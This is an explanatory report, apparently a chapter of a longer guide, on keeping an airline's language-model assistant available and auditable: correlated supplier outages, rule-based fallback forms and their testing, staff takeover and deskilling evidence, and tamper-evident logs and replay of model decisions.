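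Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Their errors began within minutes of each other, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to other companies that use its computers, without naming them. Anthropic, a SpaceXAI customer, agreed in May to use all the capacity of one Memphis data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and it also uses a second one there. But Anthropic didn't say whether a problem in Memphis caused its outage. OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour later and was probably a separate fault.

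The timing alone doesn't prove a common cause. If each of three suppliers had 22 two-hour outages a year at random times, making each about 99.5% available, all three would be down at once about every 600 years. But suppliers report smaller incidents far more often. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists six at Anthropic between November 10 and 16, although one affected only purchases and another only a link to Microsoft 365. If each supplier had three two-hour incidents a week, all three would overlap by chance about every 20 months.

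Some kinds of failover would still have worked that morning. OpenAI's notice lists ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so an airline that switched to OpenAI's models through the API may have had no trouble. Google's Gemini may also have been available. Some users complained about it, but Google reported no incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

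Even switching to another Anthropic model would have helped. Anthropic listed versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus as affected, but no version of Sonnet or Haiku. Sonnet 5 had a separate incident that day, but it lasted only 22 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

On November 23, switching between Anthropic's models would have been much less useful. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 "and other Claude models" as affected. The errors lasted from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Many requests probably still succeeded, since Anthropic deployed a fix after 18 minutes and IsAIDownNow's worst rating was that some users reported problems. Anthropic did not give a cause in its updates.

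A second model from the same supplier protects against a fault in one model, but often not against a fault in the network both use. In December 2025, a mistake in Anthropic's network settings blocked traffic to the computers behind Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

### The formulas

Let *u* be the share of time that a supplier is down. If two suppliers fail independently, the share of time that both are down is

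$$U=u^2$$

A supplier that is 99.5% available has *u* = 0.005. A year has 525,600 minutes, so one such supplier is down for 2,628 minutes a year, or about 44 hours. Two such suppliers are down at the same time for 0.005² × 525,600 minutes a year, or about 13 minutes.

Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several components meant to back each other up, such as a fault in a data centre that two suppliers rent. If *β* is the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from common causes, then

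$$U=\beta u+\big((1-\beta)u\big)^2$$

With *β* = 10%, this gives 0.0005 + 0.0045², or 273 minutes of downtime a year. Common causes account for 263 of those minutes, and chance overlaps for about 11. A third supplier that shared the same common causes would remove almost all of the 11 minutes but none of the 263.

A rule-based path helps when both suppliers are down. Let *a* be its availability and *c* its coverage, the share of failures in which the switch to it happens correctly and in time. The share of time with no working path is then

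$$U_{\text{rules}}=U\,(1-c\,a)$$

With 95% coverage and 99.9% availability, 1 − *ca* is 0.051, so the 273 minutes without service fall to about 14. But this applies only to requests that the forms can handle, 60% of the airline's traffic. The other 40% still have no service for 273 minutes.

The table counts both groups, assuming that the airline's 10,000 daily requests arrive evenly through the day and that switching between suppliers always works.

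| Arrangement | Minutes a year without service: requests the forms can handle | Minutes a year without service: free text | Requests not served in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2,628 | 2,628 | 18,250 |
| One supplier and the forms | 134 | 2,628 | 7,858 |
| Two suppliers, independent | 13 | 13 | 91 |
| Two suppliers, 10% of downtime shared | 273 | 273 | 1,899 |
| The same two suppliers and the forms | 14 | 273 | 818 |

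For plain cancellations, a form is a better backup than a second supplier that shares some downtime with the first, but only the second supplier helps with free text. An airline that can afford just one backup should therefore choose based on its urgent requests. If most are cancellations close to the 24-hour deadline, it should keep the form.

With two suppliers, the forms save 1,081 requests a year, about 0.03% of the total. If the forms cost $100,000 a year to maintain, as in the earlier example, each saved request costs about $92. With one supplier, they save 10,392 requests a year at about $10 each. A second supplier therefore removes much of the reason to build a rule-based path from scratch, but not the reason to keep forms that already handle ordinary traffic.

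### Which numbers matter most

Coverage matters more than the forms' own availability. If the airline raises coverage from 95% to 99%, the time without service falls from 14 minutes to three. If it instead raises the forms' availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the time without service stays close to 14 minutes.

In the table, failover between suppliers has 100% coverage. If the switch to the second supplier also fails one time in 20, the time with neither model available rises from 273 minutes to 391.

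The formula for the forms also assumes that they keep working when both suppliers fail. On July 23, 2026, a failure during network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic to and from a region. The company's services took nearly seven hours to recover fully, according to OpenAI (2026). If the airline ran its website with the same provider in the same region, its forms could have failed too. If a fifth of the 273 minutes come from faults that also stop the forms, the time without service for a plain cancellation rises from 14 minutes to 66, and better coverage can't bring it below 55.

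*β* is the hardest value to find, but the September outage gives a rough idea of it. Claude's errors overlapped with OpenAI's routing error for 34 minutes and with Grok's outage for 166. If Claude is down for 2,628 minutes in a year, those overlaps are 1.3% and 6.3% of its downtime. OpenAI's later errors could raise the first figure to 3.5%. These figures cover a single morning, so other overlaps during the year would raise them. They also include any overlap that happened by chance. For planning, 10% seems reasonable for two suppliers that share a data centre, and perhaps pessimistic for two that don't.

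Suppliers are more likely to share some kinds of fault than others. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two suppliers can easily share infrastructure, because both may rent from the same data-centre or network company. They could also share an inference engine fault if both use the same open-source engine. A badly configured model should normally affect only the supplier that configured it.

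Suppliers that share no equipment can still fail together, because when one goes down its customers switch to another and can overload it. When ChatGPT went down in June 2024, the search service Perplexity told visitors that a surge in requests had put it over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). An airline whose backup is a popular model may have to compete for capacity with everyone else who switches to it.

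Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that a second supplier counts as a separate path only if it shares no infrastructure with the first. This is good advice but hard to follow, because customers often can't find out where a model runs. Anthropic's use of data centre capacity in Memphis is unusually well documented. An airline can at least ask both suppliers which data centres and network companies they use, and write the answers into their contracts.

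### Published uptime figures

Reliable figures for *u* are scarce too. *Is AI Down Today* (2026), a blog post, reports that OpenAI's 12 core components were up about 99.83% of the time over 90 days in the first half of 2026. That rate would mean about 15 hours of downtime a year, roughly a third of the 44 hours in the example.

The availability a customer gets may differ from the published number. OpenAI warns on its status page that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. Suppose 99.83% is the average for the 12 components and all the downtime was in one of them. That component would have been down for about 44 hours in 90 days, so a customer who depended on it would have had only 98% availability.

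Common causes of failure matter more as availability improves. If both suppliers are available 99.83% of the time and 10% of their downtime comes from shared causes, they are down at the same time for about 91 minutes a year, and only about one of those minutes comes from chance overlaps.

An airline should therefore measure availability itself by sending each supplier a short test request every minute from the system that passengers use. It should record which suppliers fail in the same minute, because two annual percentages don't show how much of the downtime overlaps. After a year it will have its own estimate of *β*, although one long outage could change that estimate a lot.

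The airline should also weight the minutes by traffic. The September outage lasted from mid-morning to just after noon on the US east coast. If twice as many passengers as usual make requests at that time, twice as many requests fail in each minute of downtime. The length of each outage also matters. A passenger can try again after a one-minute failure, so 273 one-minute failures do much less harm than one outage of four and a half hours.

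### When the model answers but has become worse

A wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success in availability figures. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept responding. A customer who measured only whether replies arrived would not have detected the problem.

Small drops in quality can do more damage than outages. Suppose the airline's model normally handles 97% of requests correctly, and a faulty update lowers this to 90% for three days. That adds 2,100 mistakes, more than the 1,899 requests the airline loses in a year because both suppliers are down at the same time. The affected passengers also don't get an error message sending them to the form, and some have the wrong booking.

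The formula for the forms doesn't apply here unless a monitor or a member of staff detects the drop, and a small drop can take hours or days to detect. A better measure combines availability *A* with the share *q* of answered requests that the system handles correctly:

$$S=A\,q$$

If *A* is 99.95% and *q* is 97%, then *S* is about 96.95%. Perfect availability would raise *S* by only 0.05 percentage points, while one fewer mistake per hundred requests would raise it by about one point. For most of the airline's traffic, money spent on checking plans therefore does more good than money spent on reducing downtime. The exception is requests with deadlines, because getting no answer in time can be as harmful as getting a wrong one.

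Failover can also lower quality. A second model may misread requests that the first one understood, so the airline has to test both with the same plan language and example requests. If the second model handles only 90% of requests correctly, it is still much better than nothing, but the airline should ask for confirmation more often while using it.

### Losing access while the service is working

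Uptime figures also leave out days when a model is working but a particular customer can't use it. This happens less often than an outage but can last much longer.

Model retirement is the most predictable cause of failure. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4.5 Preview in July. Three months is enough time to test a replacement if the airline reads the notice and knows which of its functions use the old model. A system that requests a retired model by name receives errors until somebody changes the name in its settings.

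A supplier can also cut off one customer with much less warning. In June 2025, the head of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said Anthropic had ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Reports at the time said Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. An airline is unlikely to be in that position, but it could lose access over a billing dispute or a suspected breach of the supplier's rules.

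If the airline has one supplier, gets five days' notice of losing it and needs three weeks to choose and test another, it will have no model for 16 days. That affects 160,000 requests, about as many as ordinary outages would affect in nine years at 99.5% availability. The forms could handle up to 96,000 of those requests, and a second supplier that the airline had already tested would handle nearly all of them.

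Suppliers can also lose access to their own suppliers. After SpaceXAI agreed to lease computers to Anthropic, Musk wrote that his company could take them back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. An airline that uses Claude would have no say in such a dispute.

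Governments can also order customers to stop using a model. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the order.

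The order didn't apply to private companies in general, so an airline could have kept using Claude. But the order covered Anthropic's technology wherever it ran, so failing over from Anthropic's own servers to Claude on another company's cloud wouldn't have helped an agency. The agency would have needed a different company's model or a path with no model.

Cornelißen recommends another option, a smaller model that runs on the customer's own hardware. It could handle some of the airline's free-text requests that the forms can't, and it would keep working if the supplier's network failed. It still needs testing and a computer powerful enough to run it, and it could misread requests more often than the main model. If the licence lets the airline keep using its copy, the developer can't retire it remotely, although a government could still order the airline to stop using it.

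## Testing the path and keeping people able to take over

The availability gains calculated so far depend on the forms working when the airline suddenly needs them. Amazon almost never relies on a fallback in this way. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues that fallback paths are hard to test, hide faults for years and often make an outage worse. He defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, so his objection covers a rule-based path beside a language model.

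### How a fallback stopped Amazon's warehouses

Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show how quickly each product could ship. The information was in a supply-chain database, and some pages listed 25 or more products, so the web servers sent more queries than the database could answer. The engineers gave each web server a cache, a separate program that kept copies of the answers. As a fallback, if a cache failed, its web server would query the database directly.

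This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database directly, and the database locked up. The web servers were stuck waiting for it, so the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses, which needed the same database to send out orders, stopped worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

A surge like this is easy to underestimate. If caches answer 95% of queries, the database normally receives only the other 5%, so losing the caches multiplies its load by 20.

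Gabrielson calls the thinking behind the fallback illogical. Amazon didn't need the caches if the database could handle every query, and if it couldn't, the fallback would fail whenever many servers used it at once. The problem appeared only when many servers lost their caches together, so a test that disabled one cache wouldn't have revealed it.

Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. Like the personal note on the airline's confirmation emails, these could be left out during a failure. AWS's design guidance, *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, now recommends leaving out the failed part of a page and showing the rest. It also advises engineers to test any path meant for failures, make it much simpler than the main one, and generally avoid fallback.

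The objection is weaker for the airline than for Amazon. Gabrielson asks why anyone would use the main path if the fallback is more reliable. The airline needs the main path because the forms can handle only 60% of requests. Gabrielson would rather spend money on making the main path more reliable, but a company that rents its model can do little about the supplier's outages except add another supplier. His evidence is also limited to Amazon's experience. He describes one outage in detail and doesn't count the times a fallback helped.

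Still, the airline could easily repeat Amazon's mistake. Suppose the assistant reads flight times from a cache, while the forms read them from the reservation database that check-in desks also use. An outage at the model's supplier would send passengers to the forms, and the extra queries could slow down check-in at every airport. The airline should limit how many queries the forms can send, so that in a surge some passengers have to try again later but check-in continues.

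### Running both paths all the time

When a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it continuously alongside the main path and treating its answers as equally valid. A service might get an answer from each path and pick one at random. He would then call this failover, although the forms and the model would still be different mechanisms.

An airline that tries its rules first already does most of this, because the forms handle 6,000 requests a day. An airline that sends everything to the model has to create the traffic deliberately. It could send 5% of the simple requests, or 300 a day, to the forms. If a bug affects a share *f* of form requests, the probability that at least one of *n* requests runs into it is

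$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At 300 requests a day, a bug that affects one request in 1,000 has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. At 6,000 requests a day, the chance is over 99% on the first day. The airline also has to notice the failure, so it should compare each completed form with the resulting booking record.

Running both paths is a good way to catch hidden bugs in the fallback, but it reveals less about how the fallback handles surges. If Amazon had made 5% of its web servers query the database directly every day, the database might have handled the load, and the engineers would have concluded that the fallback worked. Brooker makes a similar point in *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes*, based on experience at AWS. Large failures that hit many machines together are rare, so engineers usually haven't tested how a system reacts to them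 at its current size. Companies also tend to cut the spare capacity needed for such failures because they seldom use it.

One remedy Brooker describes is to have the system do the same amount of work all the time, even if much of it is wasted. For the airline, ordinary code could look up the booking and run the form's three cancellation checks on every cancellation request, including those the model handles. Losing the model would then add fewer database queries. This wastes some computing, but a few database queries usually cost much less than a call to a language model.

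### A test procedure

Even constant use of the form doesn't test the switch from the model to the form, and in the earlier calculations coverage mattered more than the form's availability. The airline therefore needs several kinds of test.

1. Send a regular share of live requests to the forms, as described above.
2. Inject faults into individual requests and check that each one reaches the form.
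3. Simulate the full load of an outage, including passengers who try again.
4. Switch the model off on planned days, with staff doing the work that the forms can't.
5. Compare the results with pass marks set beforehand, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, the forms or the amount of traffic.

Injecting a fault means causing it on purpose. A test program can block the connection to the model's supplier, delay an answer until the passenger has already used the form, or cut off the model just after the executor has charged $80 for a flight change. It can also swap in plans that cancel the wrong trip and count how many the monitor catches. Testers should use test bookings for faults that could cost someone money. They can try a blocked connection on a few real requests, since the passenger only has to use the form.

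A few successful tests prove little. If *n* independent tests all succeed, the airline can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

Twelve monthly tests without a failure establish coverage of only 78% or more. It takes 59 successes to establish 95%, and 299 to establish 99%. Automatic tests on single requests can reach these numbers in a day. But 299 tests with blocked connections are evidence only about that type of failure, so the airline needs a separate series of tests for each other type, such as slow answers or malformed plans.

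Drills without the model can reveal problems that nobody thought to inject. For example, staff may write their replies with a tool that uses the same model, so they would lose it just when their work increases. The airline should start with one function for one hour, because a whole day would leave staff with 400 hours of work, compared with about 17 for an average hour. It should announce the first few drills. Later ones can be a surprise to everyone except a manager who can end the drill.

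### When all 10,000 requests move at once

Ten thousand requests a day average about seven a minute. At a busy time the rate might be twice that, or 14 a minute. If the switch to the forms takes ten minutes at that rate, 139 passengers will be waiting by the time it finishes. If they all come back within five minutes, they and the new arrivals will make about 42 passengers a minute.

If the airline tries its rules first, the forms receive about four requests a minute on a normal day, so the surge is ten times their usual load. If they normally receive only the 300 test requests a day, the surge is 200 times that load.

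An ordinary web server can handle 42 passengers a minute, but other parts of the path may not be able to. Each passenger needs a login code by text message, and the airline's contract might allow only 20 codes a minute. After five minutes, about 110 passengers would be waiting for a code, and clearing the queue would take another 18 minutes. Passengers who press "send again" would make the queue longer. A load test should therefore include the messaging company, or at least a simulation with the same limit.

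Staff are a tighter limit. At the busy rate, 333 free-text requests arrive each hour, and at six minutes each they would occupy more than 33 people. If the airline can pick out the urgent ones by departure date, and their share is the same as before, only 25 an hour need an immediate answer. That is 2.5 hours of work per hour, which three people could handle without delays if requests arrived evenly and all took six minutes. Under the usual queueing theory assumptions of random arrivals and highly variable handling times, passengers would wait about eight minutes on average with three people and just over one minute with four.

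The airline can use these figures to set its pass marks:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Injected faults of each kind that lead to a correct switch | All of at least 299 |
| Time until the form appears after a fault | Under 25 seconds, with a 20-second timeout |
| Requests within the form's scope that it completes correctly | At least 99% |
| Calls to any model from the form | None |
| Load test | 42 passengers a minute for five minutes, with no delay at check-in |
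| Average wait for staff with an urgent request | Under two minutes |
| Double charges or conflicting bookings after the switch | None |

The airline should reset the load target as it grows. If its traffic doubles in two years, an old test result is weak evidence of whether the forms can handle an outage.

### When people have to take over

Official guidance allows manual operation as a fallback, and the airline relies on staff for everything the forms can't do. But people may not do a job well if they rarely do it.

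*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, mainly for industrial plants. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Taking over also requires knowing what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. The operator also usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

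Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that is impossible. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Her paper is a short argument based on earlier research, with no new measurements, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of machine.

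Air France flight 447 is an extreme case of a sudden handover. On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. The autopilot disconnected, and two surprised copilots had to fly by hand.

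One of the copilots pulled the nose up. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe limits. It then stalled, because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't identify the stall either. The main speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

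Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Pilots practised recovering from the approach to a stall in a simulator, but at low altitude and when they expected the warning. The BEA recommended regular manual flying exercises, including at high altitude. It also found that the cockpit displayed many messages, but none that identified the airspeed problem.

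Based on both findings, the airline should run some drills without warning, and its handover message should include what has failed and what to do. "Assistant down since 10:40, use the form for cancellations" is more useful than a dozen separate error messages.

The accident is weaker evidence that automation erodes skill, because the copilots had never had the relevant training and so couldn't have forgotten it. Airline staff also have much more time than the copilots did, since they can put a passenger on hold. But their job is harder in another way, because a language model can start misreading dates without any warning, while an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects.

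### Whether skill fades

The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

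The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

A change in the patients might explain the decline, though. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, which freed up appointments, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than before they had it. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill or attention, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they call for randomised trials to settle the question.

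A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
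|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group's results were about the same before and after the AI's removal, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things and only the Polish estimate is adjusted for patients' age and sex.

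The studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had lost the AI for good, while the Polish doctors knew they would have it again in a few days. An unexpected outage is more like the Polish case, because staff expect the model to return. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused without it. If they are right, staff may put off difficult work or take less care during an outage.

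Finding polyps on a moving image is very different from applying fare rules, which staff can look up. Office work is a closer comparison. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The same article reports a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The engineers with the assistant learned less, rather than losing skills they already had, and this may be the bigger problem for the airline in the long run. Staff who handled requests before the airline had its assistant will eventually leave, and their replacements may never have changed a booking without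 it.

Regular practice takes fairly little staff time. If the airline has 40 people who might have to take over, each could spend an hour a week handling requests without any AI. At six minutes per request, they would handle 400 a week, or 1.4% of the free-text requests. Those 40 hours are a tenth of what staff would need for one day without the model. The requests should be a random sample so that staff practice the ordinary changes that would make up most of their work in an outage. They get little of that practice from the odd cases they already handle, which don't fit the plan language.

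### Too many requests for the people available

Even skilled staff can't help much if too many requests reach them at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over.

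*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped in the middle of rides. Some blocked other Waymo cars, as a Stanford CIS commentary points out, so clearing the street could mean moving them in a particular order. Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). That could have made it harder for the cars to contact anyone, although Waymo doesn't mention it.

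Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the San Francisco outage, it responded by giving the cars more information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it may remove some human checks in unusual conditions. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how much more capacity it needed. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should require proof that such cars can handle an earthquake.

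In both the Waymo and airline cases, one event can make many cars or passengers need the same few people. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's driving software was still running and sending requests for confirmation, whereas the airline's staff would be replacing a model that had stopped. A stationary car also blocks a street, unlike a delayed refund.

The airline would have this problem if a storm coincided with a model outage. Let *λ* be the number of urgent requests per hour, *c* the number of staff and *μ* the number of requests that each can handle per hour. The staff can keep up only if

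$$\lambda<c\mu$$

Four people handling ten requests an hour each can handle 40 an hour, well above the usual 25 urgent requests. If the storm raises urgent requests to 60 an hour, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, 60 passengers are waiting, and the last of them will wait another hour and a half, by which time some flights will have left.

Bringing in more staff takes time, but the airline can also reduce the number of separate decisions. If 40 of the 60 hourly requests concern the same cancelled flight, one person can choose a replacement flight with enough seats, and ordinary code can offer it to all 40 passengers. That leaves about 21 decisions an hour, which four people can handle even if some passengers turn down the offer.

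## Keeping records that an auditor can replay

After a storm or an outage, the airline may have to explain a particular cancellation to a passenger, an insurer or a court, perhaps a year later. By then it may have changed its rules and replaced its model. The booking database shows only that the trip is cancelled, but an auditor needs to establish five things:

1. what the passenger asked for
2. what plan the system produced
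3. which rules it applied to the plan
4. what it then did
5. whether the model, the form or a member of staff handled the request.

### One complete log entry

Suppose the passenger with two trips to Denver asks to cancel the one on June 13. The model writes a plan that cancels the June 3 trip, and she presses "yes" without reading the confirmation question. In the log entry below, K7Q is the June 3 booking and M2R is the June 13 booking.

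| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 58213, May 18, 2027, 12:10:04 UTC, customer 40117, by chat: "Please cancel my Denver trip on the 13th" |
| Path | Model; no switch to the form, no staff involved |
| Lookups before planning | K7Q: Boston to Denver, June 3, $310, bought 09:02. M2R: Boston to Denver, June 13, $310, bought 09:05 |
| Model | Supplier's version 2027-04-02, temperature 1.0, instructions version 31, full input and output attached |
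| Plan | Plan language version 6. (1) Check that nothing on K7Q is flown. (2) Count the hours from purchase to request. (3) If nothing is flown and the hours are 24 or fewer, cancel K7Q; otherwise stop |
| Plan check | Checker version 3.2, rules version 14, first attempt, no rule broken |
| Tool results | Nothing flown: true. Hours: 3.1 |
| Confirmation | Question: "Cancel Boston to Denver, June 3, one passenger, $310?" Answer: yes, 12:10:31 |
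| Actions | Executor version 8. Cancelled K7Q at 12:10:32, read the status back as "cancelled", queued a $310 refund |
| Fingerprints | One each for the accepted plan, this entry and the previous entry |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Because each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute the fingerprints in all later entries to hide the edit. Someone with full control of the log could do that, so the airline should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day.

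The executor can use the plan's fingerprint to confirm that it is about to run the plan the checker accepted. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check in a system where language models develop trading strategies. In 14 of 30 runs, the researchers swapped the strategy after the reviewer had approved it. The check caught all 14 swaps, and without it all 14 went through.

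A log can look complete when it isn't. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a study of how consistently agents repeat their decisions, describes problems with its own logs. When a decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the tool results empty, so nobody could use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the decision. The software also filled in a default decision when it couldn't read the model's output, without marking it as a default. The airline should therefore record in its log when ordinary code, rather than the model, determined the outcome.

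### Replaying the decision

An auditor can replay the cancellation in four steps.

1. Load version 14 of the rules and the matching versions of the checker and executor. The airline must have kept all of these, because a version number is useless without the version.
2. Run the stored plan through the checker.
3. Run the plan with the executor disconnected from the booking system. When the plan calls a tool, the replay program supplies the recorded result, provided that the call and its arguments match the log.
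4. Compare every step with the log and stop at the first difference.

The checker accepts the plan again. The recorded results are "nothing flown" and 3.1 hours, so the executor again reaches the step that cancels K7Q. The auditor now knows that the system followed its rules and that they permitted this cancellation.

Replay works only if the code takes all its changing inputs from the log. If the executor read the current time during a replay a year later, it would count more than 8,700 hours since the purchase and refuse the cancellation. ActiveGraph, a system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), forbids agents' code from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. Its strict replay mode compares each event with the log and identifies the first one that differs, but the system doesn't enforce the ban in advance. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the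 log must also record scheduling decisions because the order of events can affect the result.

The airline can also replay old plans under new rules. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, recommends this for testing a change of policy, because the replay needs no model and changes no real records. The airline could write a rule that compares the date in a passenger's message with the date in the plan, and run it on last month's 120,000 free-text requests. The airline would then learn how many wrong cancellations the rule would have stopped and how many false alarms it would have raised.

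But replay starts from the stored plan, so it can't show why the model chose K7Q when the message said "the 13th". The form would have left no such gap, because the passenger would have picked June 3 from a list herself and code would have done the rest.

### Why running the model again may give a different plan

An auditor might try to fill a gap in the records by sending the same message to the same model. *NovaFabric* (2026) warns that people also call this "replay", although it is a new run that may give a different result.

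As explained at the start, other customers' requests can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the least random setting. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

A model adds up long lists of numbers to score each possible next token. The software splits up these additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If a request first ran at 12:10 on a busy day, an auditor who reruns it on a quiet night may therefore get slightly different scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this change in batch size is the main cause of the variation. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable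 order.

Small differences in the scores can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the lab's 1,000 answers to a question about the physicist Richard Feynman, the first 102 tokens were identical. After that, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". This difference is harmless, but in an airline's plan the token that differs could be part of a booking number.

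The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability varied several times as much in tests with BF16, a common 16-bit format, as with FP16, which keeps more digits.

Agents can magnify these differences because each action affects the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a model attempted 980 web development tasks twice at temperature zero and passed 113 of them (11.5%) in only one of the two attempts. Some of the variation in these tests may have come from the tools. A cancellation plan should also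 vary less, because it is much shorter than a programming task.

Many customers can't set the temperature to zero anyway. Anthropic's recent models reject that setting, as mentioned earlier, and a user's error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model accepted only the default of 1. The supplier may also have retired the model by the time of the audit.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a rerun may differ from the original run for reasons outside the model. In their example of a customer-support agent, the model's input includes the refund policy, the account history and the list of tools, any of which may have changed. A fair rerun therefore needs the full stored input, not just the customer's message.

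An airline that runs its own model can make its output repeatable, though this slows the model down, as mentioned earlier. An exact rerun only produces the same wrong plan, so the auditor can learn more by changing one detail at a time. If "June 13" gives the right plan and "the 13th" doesn't, the wording probably contributed to the mistake.

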